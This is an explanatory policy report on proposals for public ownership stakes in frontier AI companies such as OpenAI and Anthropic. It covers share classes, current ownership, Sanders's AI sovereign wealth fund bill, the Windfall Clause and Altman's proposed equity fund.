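# Public ownership stakes in frontier AI companies: sharing the gains and overseeing the technology

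## What a public stake is and who owns AI developers now

A public stake in a company is a block of shares owned by a government, or held for citizens by a fund or in personal accounts. Governments have long held stakes in oil producers, airlines, banks and railways. In 2026, US politicians of both parties and OpenAI itself proposed extending public ownership to frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general AI models, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI.

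The proposals aim to share the wealth that AI creates and to give the public a say in how the companies develop it, though these two aims do not always go together. Some advocates want a large stake with voting rights, while others want a small one that pays citizens. Critics would instead tax and regulate the companies without changing who owns them, or have the state own compute, the chips and data centres that AI runs on. Much of this dispute depends on what a share entitles its owner to under company law.

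### What a share gives its owner

An ordinary share carries a claim on money, a vote, some influence over who sits on the board, and some information.

Shareholders can get money from a company through dividends or by selling their shares. If the directors pay out profit, each share receives an equal part, called a dividend. If they keep the profit in the business, the shares should rise in value, but their owner gets cash only by selling. Fast-growing companies often pay no dividend, so a shareholder can be very rich on paper and have little to spend. The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, held shares and rights to shares worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). Its grants that year came to about $41 million. A public fund with the same holding would also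 have to choose between waiting and selling.

Shareholders elect the directors and vote on a few large matters, such as a merger or a change to the company's charter. The directors appoint a chief executive, who decides which model to train and when to release it without a shareholder vote. Under ordinary voting rules, a majority can fill every seat on the board, so a minority owner usually gets a seat only by bargaining for one. Spark Capital, a venture capital firm, gained board representation at Anthropic when it led a $450 million funding round in 2023, according to KSL's *Factbox-From Amazon to Google, the deep-pocketed investors in Anthropic*.

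A board seat gives access to internal plans and test results, while ordinary shareholders see only the accounts and whatever else the company has to publish. Directors must keep most of that internal information confidential. They also owe their duty to the company, not to whoever nominated them, so a government's nominee could not simply take orders from a minister.

A company's charter can separate these rights by creating different classes of shares. Suppose a company has 100 shares, is worth $10,000 and pays $200 in dividends this year, so each share is worth $100 and earns $2. The table compares four stakes a government might hold in it.

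| The public's holding | Value and yearly dividend | Votes | What the government can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 non-voting shares | $1,000 and $20 | None; the other 90 shares decide | Collect the money |
| 10 voting shares | $1,000 and $20 | 10 of 100 | Vote and argue, but lose whenever a majority disagrees |
| 50 voting shares | $5,000 and $100 | 50 of 100 | Block anything that needs a majority, but pass nothing alone |
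| 1 golden share, on top of the 100 | Close to nothing | A veto on named decisions | Stop those decisions and no others |

A shareholder needs more than half the votes to guarantee control of a company, because an even split produces a deadlock. But many small shareholders never vote, so a holder with half the shares, or even much less, can win most ballots. Non-voting shares further reduce the stake needed for control. If 60 of a company's 100 shares had no vote, 21 of the remaining 40 would be enough to run it.

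A golden share, by contrast, lets a government veto the decisions named in the company's charter, regardless of how much of the company it owns. The US government obtained one in U.S. Steel in 2025, when Nippon Steel bought the company. Such a share costs the state little, but if the charter lists a sale of the company or a move abroad and not the training of new models, the share gives the government no say over training. A veto also cannot make a company do something it does not want to do, such as spend more on safety.

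### How a state gets shares, and who can hold them

The simplest way for a state to acquire shares is to buy them. It can buy from existing owners, who keep the money, or buy new shares from the company, which helps fund the company's growth. Anthropic's stock market listing in November 2026 consisted almost entirely of new shares. The offering raised about $93.5 billion, of which $91.6 billion went to the company (Anthropic, 2026). Someone who wants a public stake in order to slow AI development might hesitate to fund a company's growth in this way. A state can also compel owners to sell, though the US Constitution requires the US government to pay them just compensation.

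A company can also issue new shares and give them away. No cash leaves the business, and the existing owners bear the cost. To give the public 5%, the invented company would have to issue about 5.26 new shares, which is 5% of the new total of 105.26. The company is still worth $10,000, so each old share falls from $100 to $95. To give the public half, it would issue 100 new shares, and each old share would fall to $50.

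A tax that companies pay in shares works by the same arithmetic, but it doesn't require the owners' consent, and a government can repeat it. If a company had to issue the public new shares equal to 2% of its existing ones every year, the public would own about 18% after ten years and 33% after twenty, assuming the company issued no other shares and the public sold none. In 1976 Rudolf Meidner, an economist for Sweden's trade unions, proposed a similar scheme for much of the Swedish economy, in which large companies would issue new shares each year, in proportion to their profits, to funds that employees controlled.

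The last two routes depend on a company needing government support. A government may turn a grant into shares, as the US did with Intel in 2025, or take shares in return for a rescue, as it did with General Motors in 2009. Neither route fits the leading AI developers well at present. According to *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the company's share-sale filing by the commentator Mowshowitz (2026), Anthropic had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion of it before it listed. A company with that much cash has little reason to trade shares for public money. Unless a crash changes that, a US government that wants a sizeable stake will have to pay close to the market price, persuade the owners, or legislate.

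The treasury, an independent fund, or individual citizens can hold a public stake. If the treasury holds it, a minister decides how to vote the shares and when to sell them, and the income goes into the general budget. An independent fund has a board and a legal mandate that limit politicians' control over the shares; Norway's central bank manages that country's sovereign wealth fund this way. With personal accounts, each citizen owns a small number of shares or fund units outright. Policymakers then have to decide whether people may sell (if they may, many of the shares will probably end up with richer buyers) and who votes the shares in several hundred million tiny holdings.

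### Who owns the developers in December 2026

The figures below for Anthropic come from its final prospectus, as summarised in *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today's IPO* (Lichtenberg, 2026). OpenAI is a private company, and the best breakdown of its ownership is a leaked and unconfirmed document from April 2026, which Longport's *Leaked OpenAI Equity Structure* reproduces in part. xAI merged into Elon Musk's rocket company SpaceX in February 2026, and Google DeepMind belongs to Google's parent, Alphabet.

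| Developer | Largest owners | Who has control | Valuation | Stock market listing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Microsoft 26.8%, OpenAI Foundation 25.8%, SoftBank 11.7%, Amazon 4.7%, Nvidia 3.5% (April 2026, unconfirmed) | OpenAI Foundation | $1.25 trillion (November 2026) | None |
| Anthropic | Amazon 14.6%, Google 13.4% (November 2026) | Its seven co-founders, through one special share | About $1.5 trillion at the offer price (November 2026) | Nasdaq, since 19 November 2026 |
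| xAI | SpaceX | Elon Musk | $250 billion at the merger (February 2026) | Through SpaceX, since June 2026 |
| Google DeepMind | Alphabet, which has many shareholders | Larry Page and Sergey Brin, with just over half of Alphabet's votes | Above $4 trillion for all of Alphabet (January 2026) | Through Alphabet; Google listed in 2004 |

SpaceX raised $85.7 billion in its June listing, according to Inquisitr's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, with valuation near $1.5 trillion* (2026). Anthropic raised more in its November listing and also sold $26 billion of non-voting shares to seven technology companies. OpenAI postponed its listing and raised money privately instead, according to Yang's *消息称 OpenAI 完成 110 亿美元首期新融资* (2026), a Chinese summary of Bloomberg's reporting.

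Valuations of Anthropic differ depending on which shares they count. The $1.5 trillion figure is "fully diluted", meaning it includes shares that do not exist yet but that employees and lenders have a right to claim. At the starting price of $83, it implies about 18 billion shares. The price rose to $97 on the first day of trading, yet Bhuiyan (2026), in *Anthropic closes first day of public trading at $1.3tn valuation*, gives a lower total, implying about 13.4 billion shares, which is roughly the number that already exist. By 3 December the price had reached about $120, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Hit Record Intraday High as Some Cybersecurity Stocks Rise* (2026). At that price, the company's existing shares are worth about $1.6 trillion, and its fully diluted value is close to the $2.2 trillion reported in ABC Bourse's *Anthropic s'envole de plus de 9%* (2026).

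Any law or agreement that promises the public a percentage of a company has to define which shares are counted. A 5% public stake in Anthropic would be about 670 million shares on the narrow count and 900 million on the wide one, a difference worth more than $25 billion at $120 a share. Amazon's holding has the same ambiguity. It was 14.6% at the listing, but Amazon also holds notes that it can exchange for shares under certain conditions, which could raise its stake to 23.6%.

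OpenAI's valuation of $1.25 trillion is even less certain, because no market prices the company daily. The figure comes from a funding round whose first part raised $11 billion, less than 1% of that amount. OpenAI had first sought a valuation of $1.5 trillion, according to Reuters's *OpenAI gets $11 billion funding at $1.25 trillion valuation* (2026). Its ownership is also changing. Amazon promised $50 billion in an earlier round, but $35 billion of that depends on OpenAI going public or reaching a technological milestone, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Valued at $852 Billion After Mega $122 Billion Round* (2026).

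As the table shows, the size of a holding has little to do with control. Amazon and Google have together put about $51 billion into Anthropic and own 28% of it, but they have no ordinary vote. Their "Class N" shares are a real example of the non-voting stake in the invented company. The founders' single share carries 50.1% of the voting power, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Projects Amazon at 14.7%, Google at 13.7%* (2026). If enough founders leave, control passes to a trust that Anthropic set up to guard its mission, as Mowshowitz explains. At OpenAI, Microsoft appears to be the largest owner, but the foundation, which owns slightly less, controls the business. Musk controls SpaceX, and Page and Brin control Alphabet, through shares that carry extra votes.

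So a public fund that bought ordinary shares would have no control over any of the four companies, however much it spent. Even if everyone who bought voting shares from Anthropic in November voted together, the founders could still outvote them on ordinary matters. This hardly matters for sharing wealth, since non-voting shares earn the same as voting ones. But if the public wants a say, the controlling owners would have to give up some of their control, either by choice or because a law requires it.

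### The foreign publics that already own a part

Several governments outside the US have already invested in AI developers as ordinary investors, through their sovereign wealth funds (state-owned investment funds).

Singapore's GIC, which manages the country's reserves, is the clearest case. It was a lead investor in Anthropic's $30 billion funding round of February 2026, which valued the company at $380 billion. By the time Anthropic listed nine months later, GIC's shares from that round had roughly tripled in value, even after accounting for the new shares Anthropic had issued in between. Temasek, another state-owned Singaporean investment company, also invested in the round. The gains help support the state budget and are not paid directly to Singaporeans.

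Gulf states have spread their money across more developers. MGX, a technology investor that Abu Dhabi set up in 2024, took part in OpenAI's $122 billion round in the spring, according to Verdict, a business news site. MGX invested in OpenAI again in November and also helped to lead the Anthropic round in which GIC invested. Qatar's state fund has bought shares in Anthropic, and the state funds of Qatar and Oman both backed xAI before it merged with SpaceX. None of these investors is among OpenAI's five largest owners in the leaked document, so any stakes they hold in OpenAI are probably a few per cent at most.

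Norway's Government Pension Fund Global has a stake in AI through ordinary stock holdings. It owns on average about 1.5% of the world's listed companies, and Alphabet is among its largest investments. That gives Norwegians a share of Google DeepMind and, through Google's holding, of Anthropic. Google's Anthropic shares were worth about $147 billion at the offer price, so every 1% of Alphabet carried an indirect claim on nearly $1.5 billion of them. American teachers and civil servants whose pension funds hold Alphabet or Amazon have similar indirect stakes. Taiwan's government also has an indirect stake in Anthropic, because it owns about 6% of the chipmaker TSMC, one of the seven companies that bought Anthropic's non-voting shares in November.

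### Where the American proposals stood

The US federal government had no comparable holding when it began to discuss one. In early June 2026 the Trump administration was in talks about a stake in OpenAI, with the details still open, according to *The Trump administration is reportedly in talks about taking a stake* (Chen, 2026). By July OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was suggesting that the leading AI companies each give 5% of their shares to a US fund, according to a Financial Times report cited in *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government* (Moon, 2026). Senator Bernie Sanders wanted a much larger stake, with voting rights. Anthropic and the White House had not discussed a government stake by 6 July, according to *Anthropic, White House Have Not Discussed Government Stake in Firm* (PYMNTS, 2026). These reports describe talks and offers but no signed agreement,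 and accounts of November's share sales at Anthropic and OpenAI do not name the US government among the buyers. The government therefore probably held no stake in either company as December began, though it could have had an unannounced understanding with OpenAI, which as a private company need not publish a list of its shareholders.

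## The case for a large public stake with votes

Senator Bernie Sanders wants the public to own half of every large AI company, with full voting rights, and to pay nothing for the shares. No other American proposal would give the public as much. Sanders argues that the public has a right to the wealth because its knowledge went into AI, and that it needs votes to refuse developments that would harm it.

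### The claim to a share

In *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, a New York Times essay from June 2026, Sanders argues that developers trained their models on books, songs, journalism, computer code, research and conversations that people had produced over generations, and that they took most of it without permission or payment. He therefore compares AI to oil and argues that AI is a public resource whose wealth the public should share.

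This argument combines a complaint about theft with a claim about inheritance. If a developer unlawfully copied a novelist's books, it owes the novelist money, and a payment to every American doesn't settle that debt. The law professor Ilya Somin makes this point in Reason's *Bernie Sanders' Dangerous and Unconstitutional Plan to Expropriate AI Firms* (2026) and thinks creators should sue for damages. Bearer-Friend and Polcz, whose law article *Sharing the Algorithm* (2025) is the basis for Sanders's plan, expect lawsuits to pay most creators little or nothing, because each case depends on its own facts. Developers also took people's conversations, faces and voices. Since the harm fell on nearly everyone, Bearer-Friend and Polcz want the compensation to go to everyone.

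The inheritance claim holds even if nobody broke the law. Developers built on what earlier generations left to all of us, so all of us have a claim on the result. Somin objects that houses, phones and refrigerators also depend on inherited knowledge, so the argument would let the state seize almost anything. A defender can answer that model developers rely on this inheritance far more, because they copy the works themselves in bulk and have nothing to sell without them, while a phone maker uses what its engineers have learned. Or the defender can accept that the argument applies widely and say that the public should own part of most large companies.

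The comparison with oil is weaker. Norway and Alaska filled their funds with revenue from resources that their governments already owned or controlled, as Tad DeHaven of the libertarian Cato Institute points out in Leddy, *Sanders calls for tax on ‘systemically important AI activity,’ payable in equity*. No government owned the world's books and conversations. Someone who accepts the inheritance claim still needs a reason why the share should be 50% rather than 5% or 20%, and why it should carry votes. Most of the people whose knowledge went into AI also live outside the US and would receive nothing.

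### Older plans for public shareholding

Some economists reached a similar proposal without arguing from training data. The British economist James Meade, who shared the Nobel prize in 1977, imagined in *Agathotopia* (1989) a state that owned roughly half of the nation's capital and used the income to pay every citizen a "social dividend". Meade called this "topsy-turvy nationalisation". A government that nationalises a company usually takes over the management and goes into debt to compensate the owners, so it gains control but little income. Meade wanted the state to collect the income and leave management in private hands.

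Matt Bruenig adapted the idea to the US in *Social Wealth Fund for America* (2018), a plan written for the People's Policy Project, the left-wing think tank he founded. A national fund would gradually acquire shares across the economy. Each adult would own one share in the fund and receive a yearly dividend, but could not sell the share. Bruenig suggested several ways to fill the fund, including levies that companies would pay in new shares.

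Both plans spread the public's holdings over many industries to limit the damage from a crash in any one of them. Sanders's fund would receive shares only in AI companies. Unlike Meade's plan, his would also require voting rights.

### Why votes as well as money

Sanders wants the public to have "the ability to stand up and say no" to harmful AI, according to Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026). The harm he talks about most is job loss, but his essay also mentions the fear that AI smarter than humans could act independently, with catastrophic results.

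Wilkins and Tucker (2026), in *How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy*, care even more about the votes. Both work at the Roosevelt Institute, a progressive think tank. They accept that AI may be a bubble, and that even at current valuations dividends would probably total tens of billions of dollars a year, which is small beside the federal budget. They are concerned that voters have no say over who sits on OpenAI's board, or whether the next data centres run on gas or wind. People already influence companies through what they buy, and public shares would let them do so as citizens too, including those who can't afford to buy much.

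Regulators can also block a company's decisions, but Bearer-Friend and Polcz argue that owners have direct access to a company's information and can act before harm occurs, while regulators tend to react afterwards. Wilkins and Tucker add that owners move faster. A clean-energy fund set up under President Biden took two years to commit its grants, and President Trump then ended the programme. By contrast, within months of gaining partial control over U.S. Steel, the Trump administration forced the company to reopen a plant in Illinois.

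But the government got that partial control through a golden share, not by owning half the company. *Should the Government Control the Major AI Firms?* (Avi-Yonah, 2026) makes a related but sympathetic criticism. Avi-Yonah, a tax scholar at the University of Michigan, thinks the main attraction of public ownership is the chance to regulate, so he would give the government a golden share in each leading developer. If the public only wants to block decisions, a veto over a specified list of them would take far less from the other owners than half their equity. But that list has to be drawn up in advance, whereas a director can object to anything that comes before the board.

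### Who would pay, and how

Sanders introduced the American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act (S. 4825) on 18 June 2026. It had no cosponsors when he unveiled it, according to Beecher Local's *Sanders bill would give U.S. stake in AI companies* (2026), and it was still in committee in August, according to BillTrack50's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* (2026). Some kind of public stake may have the "bipartisan consensus" that Polcz and Bearer-Friend (2026) claimed for public co-ownership of AI that month in *An AI Tax Could Be the Great Equalizer America Needs*, but this one hardly does. The bill lapses if Congress doesn't pass it before the current session ends on 3 January 2027.

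The levy would apply to any corporation or partnership with more than $200 million a year in receipts from AI. That covers developers and sellers of models trained with at least 10²⁵ computing operations, as well as data centres, the chips and equipment inside them, and advanced robotics. Sanders's office valued the resulting fund at $7 trillion in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*. Half of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI combined would be worth less than $2 trillion, even at the higher prices of early December. Most of the fund's value would therefore have to come from chipmakers, data-centre owners and the AI arms of the big technology companies. The argument about books and songs applies only indirectly to some of these businesses, such as chipmakers, which did not train models on those works.

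Each company would make a one-time issue of new shares, enough to give the Treasury half of every class. Including every class matters because founders often keep control through special shares. A fund that received only ordinary shares in Anthropic, for example, could never outvote the co-founders' single special share. Under the bill, the fund would also get half of that class, presumably as a second special share.

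Calling the levy "one-time" is slightly misleading, because whenever a company later issued shares to investors or employees, it would have to give the fund an equal number. The table follows the invented company from the previous section through the levy and then through a sale of shares that raises $1,000 from investors at a fair price.

| | Total shares | Price per share | Existing private owners | New investors | Public fund |
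|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the levy | 100 | $100 | $10,000 | None | None |
| After the levy | 200 | $50 | $5,000 | None | $5,000 |
| After raising $1,000 | 244.4 | $45 | $4,500 | $1,000 | $5,500 |

The fund gains $500 from the share sale, and the existing private owners lose $500. In effect, the owners pay a 50% tax on all the money the company raises by selling shares. If this rule had applied to Anthropic in November, raising $91.6 billion would have moved about $46 billion from its private owners to the public. Companies would have a strong reason to borrow instead, and to pay their staff in cash rather than shares.

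Buying back private shares would instead increase the fund's percentage stake. If the invented company bought back 10 of its 100 private shares after paying the levy, the fund would own 100 of the remaining 190 shares, a majority.

Ordinary savers would be among the private owners who lose value, since pension funds also hold these shares, as Axios' *Bernie Sanders unveils AI "tax" plan* (2026) points out. But the richest tenth of American households own most US shares, so an equal payment to everyone would probably leave the typical saver better off, if the money arrives.

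### Separating AI from everything else

Sanders wants the public to own half of Google's AI business but not half of its maps or email, so the bill would give companies 90 days to split their AI operations from the rest. The new AI company could not do any other kind of business, lend to other businesses, form joint ventures with them or share directors with them. No entity in another line of business could hold it. This would separate Google DeepMind from Alphabet, and xAI from SpaceX's rockets. The bill does not define "held", so it might also force Amazon to sell its stake in Anthropic and Microsoft to sell its stake in OpenAI.

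Ninety days is very little time for the split. AT&T took almost two years to break itself up after agreeing to in January 1982, and its local telephone companies were much easier to tell apart than AI and web search are now. Axios doubts that a large technology company could distinguish its AI business from the rest at all. The bill gives no method for this beyond its list of AI activities, so the Federal Trade Commission, which would enforce the split, would probably spend years in court over it.

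Companies might also try to leave the country. A foreign company that took over an American AI company would count as American under US tax law if the American company's former shareholders held more than half of the buyer. It would also count as American if executives still ran the group mainly from the US and at least a quarter of the group's staff, pay, assets or income were there. Groups with substantial business in their new home country are exempt. These rules don't cover companies whose founders incorporate in London or Singapore from the start. The levy applies to "any corporation", but it isn't clear how the Treasury would make a foreign company issue it shares.

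### What the fund could do with its money

Each year Congress could spend up to 5% of the fund's average value, minus running costs, on direct payments and on needs such as health care, education and housing. Sanders's office suggests this could start at more than $1,000 per person. But the bill only authorises the spending, so Congress would have to pass another law each year before anyone received a payment.

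The source of the cash is also unclear. Roll Call reported that the fund could not sell its shares and that Sanders expected to use company dividends, though he admitted that many AI companies make no profit. The bill itself only bars payouts that "require" a sale, which seems to leave the commission free to sell by choice. Bearer-Friend and Polcz, in *What A Tax On AI Can Teach The Left*, expect the fund to sell shares regularly, and also mention borrowing against them. Avi-Yonah points out that if the companies pay no dividends and the fund keeps selling, it could eventually run out of shares.

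The ban on bailouts also applies only to the fund, so Congress could still use other money to rescue a failing company. Sanders's office says that if AI companies lost value, the companies would bear the losses, not the government. The government would have paid nothing for its shares, but families who had come to rely on the payments would still feel the loss.

### Who would cast the votes

A new Independent Commission for Democratic AI, inside the Treasury, would manage the fund and vote its shares. It would have to promote worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency. It would also elect as many directors to each company's board as its votes allowed. Unlike other directors, these directors could pursue the five goals even when this harmed the company, and shareholders could not sue them for it.

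Sanders's essay promised the government equal representation on each board, but the bill could give it more. The fund would hold half the votes, and because turnout among small shareholders is usually low, it would probably win most contested seats. Sanders went well beyond the scholars who inspired him, Bearer-Friend and Polcz, who wrote in their article that they did not envision a controlling stake.

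The choice of commissioners therefore matters a great deal. The president would appoint all seven, with the Senate's consent, from lists that congressional leaders supply. The Senate majority leader would write four of the lists and the Speaker of the House three. Senior members of the minority party would be consulted on only five of them, though Sanders's office calls the lists bipartisan. No more than four commissioners could belong to one party, but a party that held the presidency and both chambers could still choose who filled the other three seats.

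Bearer-Friend and Polcz say that Sanders modelled the commission on the Federal Reserve, the US central bank. The president could dismiss commissioners only for inefficiency, neglect or malfeasance. Commissioners could not own AI shares while in office or work for an AI company for five years afterwards, and they would have to publish their votes every quarter. But Federal Reserve governors serve staggered 14-year terms, so no president can quickly replace them all, while the commissioners would serve five-year terms that the bill does not stagger. The protection against dismissal may also be weak. In May 2025 the Supreme Court let Trump remove members of two agencies with similar protection while their lawsuits continued, and it described the Federal Reserve as a special case.

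Somin warns Sanders's supporters not to create powers that they would hate to see Trump use. Wilkins and Tucker concede much of this. They write that a president could push boards to enrich the president's own family, and that a timid government might never challenge management. They want Congress to oversee the government's votes as it oversees regulation, but they don't think the public can wait for a better government, because AI is moving too fast. They also note that Franklin Roosevelt inherited the Reconstruction Finance Corporation, a modest lending agency, from Herbert Hoover and made it a major tool of the New Deal. But a worse president could also inherit a powerful commission from a better one.

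### Rivals with the same half-owner

If the fund owned half of both OpenAI and Anthropic, it would gain little when one cut prices to win customers from the other, because it would lose at the other company and the lower prices would reduce their combined revenue. American Action Forum's *An End to AI Competition?* raises this danger and compares the plan with interlocking boards, which US law restricts by barring one person from serving as a director of two competitors. The commission could appoint different people to each board, but they would all have the same goals.

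American Action Forum goes too far when it calls common ownership generally illegal. Index funds own shares in competing companies throughout the stock market, though they don't usually appoint directors. The bill also requires the commission to promote fair competition and forbids it from voting in any way that coordinates how rivals compete. The think tank doubts that anyone could enforce this when every public director has the same instructions, and that doubt seems reasonable.

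If the bill's ban on coordinating competitors did work, it could get in the way of safety. Suppose the commission wanted to delay a dangerous kind of model. Forcing a delay at one company would let the others take its customers, but forcing the same delay at all of them would arguably violate the ban. An exception for safety decisions would fix this, but the bill doesn't contain one.

### Tax or taking

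Somin thinks the levy plainly violates the constitutional requirement of just compensation, whatever Congress calls it. If calling a seizure a tax were enough to avoid that requirement, the government could take half of anyone's house the same way. The Supreme Court found a taking even when New York only required a landlord to allow a cable box on the roof.

Bearer-Friend and Polcz answer that every tax takes property without compensation, and that a tax need not be in cash. In 1929 the Supreme Court let Maryland collect a tax in oyster shells, which the state used to restore its oyster beds. They also argue that issuing new shares only lowers the value of existing shares and doesn't take them from their owners.

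They admit that one legal test could cause trouble for the levy. The test treats a demand for something interchangeable, like money, as a tax, and a demand for a specific asset as a taking. No court has decided which category listed shares fall into. Listed shares are easy to sell for cash, but OpenAI's are not listed, and half the votes in a particular company are hard to replace. The more Sanders emphasises control, the harder it is to present the levy as just another way to collect revenue. If the courts called it a taking, the government would have to pay market value, which his own office estimates at about $7 trillion.

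The levy may also be what the Constitution calls a "direct tax", which Congress must divide among the states by population unless it is a tax on income. Mississippi has just under 1% of the US population, so it would have to provide just under 1% of the revenue whether or not it had any AI companies. No levy on a few dozen companies could meet that condition. To avoid this rule, the bill calls the levy an excise, a tax on an activity, which doesn't have to be divided this way. Bearer-Friend and Polcz think courts could accept that label, but they acknowledge that the levy's economic effect looks more like that of a property tax. They call the scope of the rule "far from certain".

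### The cost of passing $200 million

A company with $199 million in AI receipts would owe nothing, while one with $201 million would owe half its equity. The smaller company's owners would gain from crossing the threshold only if the growth more than doubled the company's value. Splitting the company wouldn't avoid the levy, because the bill combines the receipts of companies under common control. The owners could probably avoid it, however, by selling the business for cash to a much larger company that had already paid the levy. That would concentrate the industry further, which is the opposite of what Sanders wants.

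Economists sometimes defend a one-time levy on existing wealth because it comes too late to discourage the investments that created that wealth. This defence fails for the Sanders bill, which would also apply to every company that passed the threshold in future. Anyone who invested in a young AI company would know that success would mean giving up half the equity. Bearer-Friend and Polcz accept that investment would fall, but they think AI is lucrative enough to withstand the tax. Their article mentions graduated rates, which would reduce the jump at $200 million, but Sanders chose a single rate.

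Critics, including R Street in *The Sanders AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act Is a Death Sentence*, fear that the US would lose its lead. Bearer-Friend and Polcz cite DeepSeek as a counterexample, since it did pathbreaking work in China, where the state plays a larger role in the economy, though they concede that its ties to the government are unclear. Sanders says Americans must be able to slow AI down, so he may even welcome less investment. But a tax on shares would take money from careful and reckless developers alike, and it would do little to slow developers in China.

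## The case for a small stake held for citizens

Many people who want the public to share in AI's profits don't want it to run the companies. They would give citizens a few per cent of the shares, or an income from those profits, and leave the founders in charge. This avoids some of the hardest questions about Sanders's plan, such as who would cast half the votes at two rival developers. Developers might also accept it, and OpenAI has proposed versions of it.

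### Shares as a hedge against lost wages

The main argument is that shares would hedge against a fall in wages, which most people depend on. If AI takes over more of the work, companies may pay less in wages and keep more as profit. Citizens who owned shares would receive some of that profit, making up for part of their lost wages.

Most Americans own too little for this to help them much. The top 1% own nearly a third of the country's wealth and the bottom half own 2.5%, according to Patterson and Mallaby in the Council on Foreign Relations podcast *Why Washington Is Considering a Stake in OpenAI*. Shares are even more concentrated. The richest tenth own 93% of them, according to Gardels in *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age*. Half of Americans worry that they or someone they live with will lose a job to AI, a June poll found, as reported in The Star's *Trump says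 he thinks AI companies will agree to 'giving back'* (2026).

Suppose an economy produces $100 of income a year, of which workers get $60 and owners of capital get $40. AI then raises the total by a fifth, to $120, but wages fall by a fifth, to $48, and the owners get $72. If the public owned 5% of all the capital, it would receive $3.60, less than a third of the $12 that workers lost. To make up the whole loss, it would need to own a sixth of the capital. A 5% stake in the AI developers alone would bring in less than $3.60, because they are only part of the economy.

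So a small stake is a partial hedge at best, though it would pay more if AI made owners much richer than this. It also works only if the profits go to the companies whose shares the public holds. Competition might force developers to sell AI cheaply, in which case most of the gain would go to the businesses that use it, or to chipmakers. People could then lose their jobs to AI while their AI shares did badly. A broadly diversified fund would be safer.

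Futurism objects that such a fund would tie the public's wellbeing to the booms and busts of the technology industry, and prefers expanding unemployment insurance or a basic income. This is a fair objection to a fund that replaces those programmes. The fund would be a hedge against AI succeeding, but if the AI boom collapsed and caused an ordinary recession, people would lose work just as their shares fell.

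### Promising the profits in advance

*The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues, 2019), an early plan for sharing AI profits, proposed that AI companies make a binding promise to give away part of any extremely large profits, rather than hand over shares. Companies would sign before any of them had a serious chance of earning such profits, when the expected cost of the promise was still low.

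The amount owed would depend on the company's profits as a fraction of gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year. It would work like income tax brackets:

| Slice of profit, as a share of gross world product | Portion the company gives away |
|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | Nothing |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | 20% |
| Above 10% | 50% |

O'Keefe and colleagues imagine a company that makes a profit of $5 trillion in 2060, when the world produces $268 trillion. It owes nothing on the first $268 billion, 1% of the next $2.4 trillion ($24 billion), and 20% of the remaining $2.3 trillion ($464 billion). The total is $488 billion, just under a tenth of its profit.

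These thresholds are very high. The world produces about $120 trillion a year, so a company would owe nothing on its first $120 billion of profit and 1% on roughly the next trillion. A company that made $1.2 trillion in a year, several times more than any company has made, would give away only about $11 billion. The clause would therefore do almost nothing for people who lost work to AI while its developers were very profitable but earning less than that.

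The thresholds were set high partly to make the promise easy to sign. American courts let directors give a company's money to charity if the company could plausibly benefit. O'Keefe and colleagues argue that a court should judge the promise by its expected cost on the day of signing. They put this cost at about $650 million for the company in their example, assuming a 1% chance of earning that windfall. The same assumptions seem to give closer to $1 billion, but either sum is small for a big technology company. They compare the promise to the stock options that Facebook gave Mark Zuckerberg in 2005, which were worth little then and billions later.

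This argument was stronger in 2019. Investors value Anthropic and OpenAI at more than $1 trillion each because they think enormous profits are a real possibility, so a generous promise would cost their shareholders much more today.

Companies can also go back on such arrangements. In 2019 OpenAI capped its investors' returns, with a limit of 100 times the investment for the first investors, and said anything above the cap would go to its nonprofit. It dropped the cap when it restructured in 2025, and the nonprofit received ordinary shares instead. O'Keefe and colleagues worried that companies might evade the clause through loopholes or creative accounting, and thought careful drafting could solve only part of the problem.

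They also accepted that a tax might be better overall. But passing a tax takes a political majority, while any willing company can adopt the clause. The clause could also pay people in any country, whereas the American plans that followed it would pay only Americans.

### Altman's tax paid in shares

*Moore's Law for Everything* (Altman, 2021) proposed an "American Equity Fund". Each company above a certain valuation would pay the fund 2.5% of its market value every year, most easily by issuing new shares. Landowners would pay 2.5% of the value of their land in cash. The fund would put money and shares into an account for every citizen over 18. Altman estimated that after a decade each citizen would receive about $13,500 a year. O'Keefe, who went on to work at OpenAI, was among those who read a draft of the essay.

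Altman preferred a tax paid in shares because companies can disguise their profits, delay them or move them abroad. He also wanted citizens to have the same interest as investors. People who own shares in Amazon want the price to rise, and if every citizen owned shares in the country's companies, they would all want those companies to do well. That could make voters less willing to support rules that cost the companies money, even useful ones. Altman saw some of this danger and wrote that the government would have to balance the desire for higher share prices against the environment and human rights.

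The yearly tax could add up to a large stake. If citizens kept all their shares, they would own about 22% of each company after ten years and almost 40% after twenty. That is close to what Sanders wants, but it would take much longer and the shares would be spread over some 250 million accounts. Many people would probably sell, however. Altman would stop them from selling or borrowing against their future payments, but apparently not from selling shares they already had. He doesn't discuss who would vote the shares.

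Altman does discuss how companies might avoid the tax. To catch those that moved abroad, he would look at how much of their revenue came from the US. For private firms with more than $1 billion in revenue, which would now include OpenAI, he would let the tax build up until they listed, or make them pay it in cash if they waited too long. Companies might also hand more cash to their shareholders instead of investing it, since a lower market value means a lower tax, and Altman had no ready answer to this problem.

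The full rate would apply only after the US economy had grown by half. Even if Congress had passed the plan in 2021, companies would probably still be paying less than 2.5%.

### From a yearly tax to a 5% gift

OpenAI's policy paper *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (April 2026) revived the idea in a vaguer form. One of its twenty proposals was a "Public Wealth Fund" that would give every citizen a stake in AI-driven growth. The fund would invest in both AI companies and businesses that use AI, and it could pay its returns directly to citizens. This design suits the hedge argument better than a stake in OpenAI alone, because it doesn't require guessing which companies will end up with the profits.

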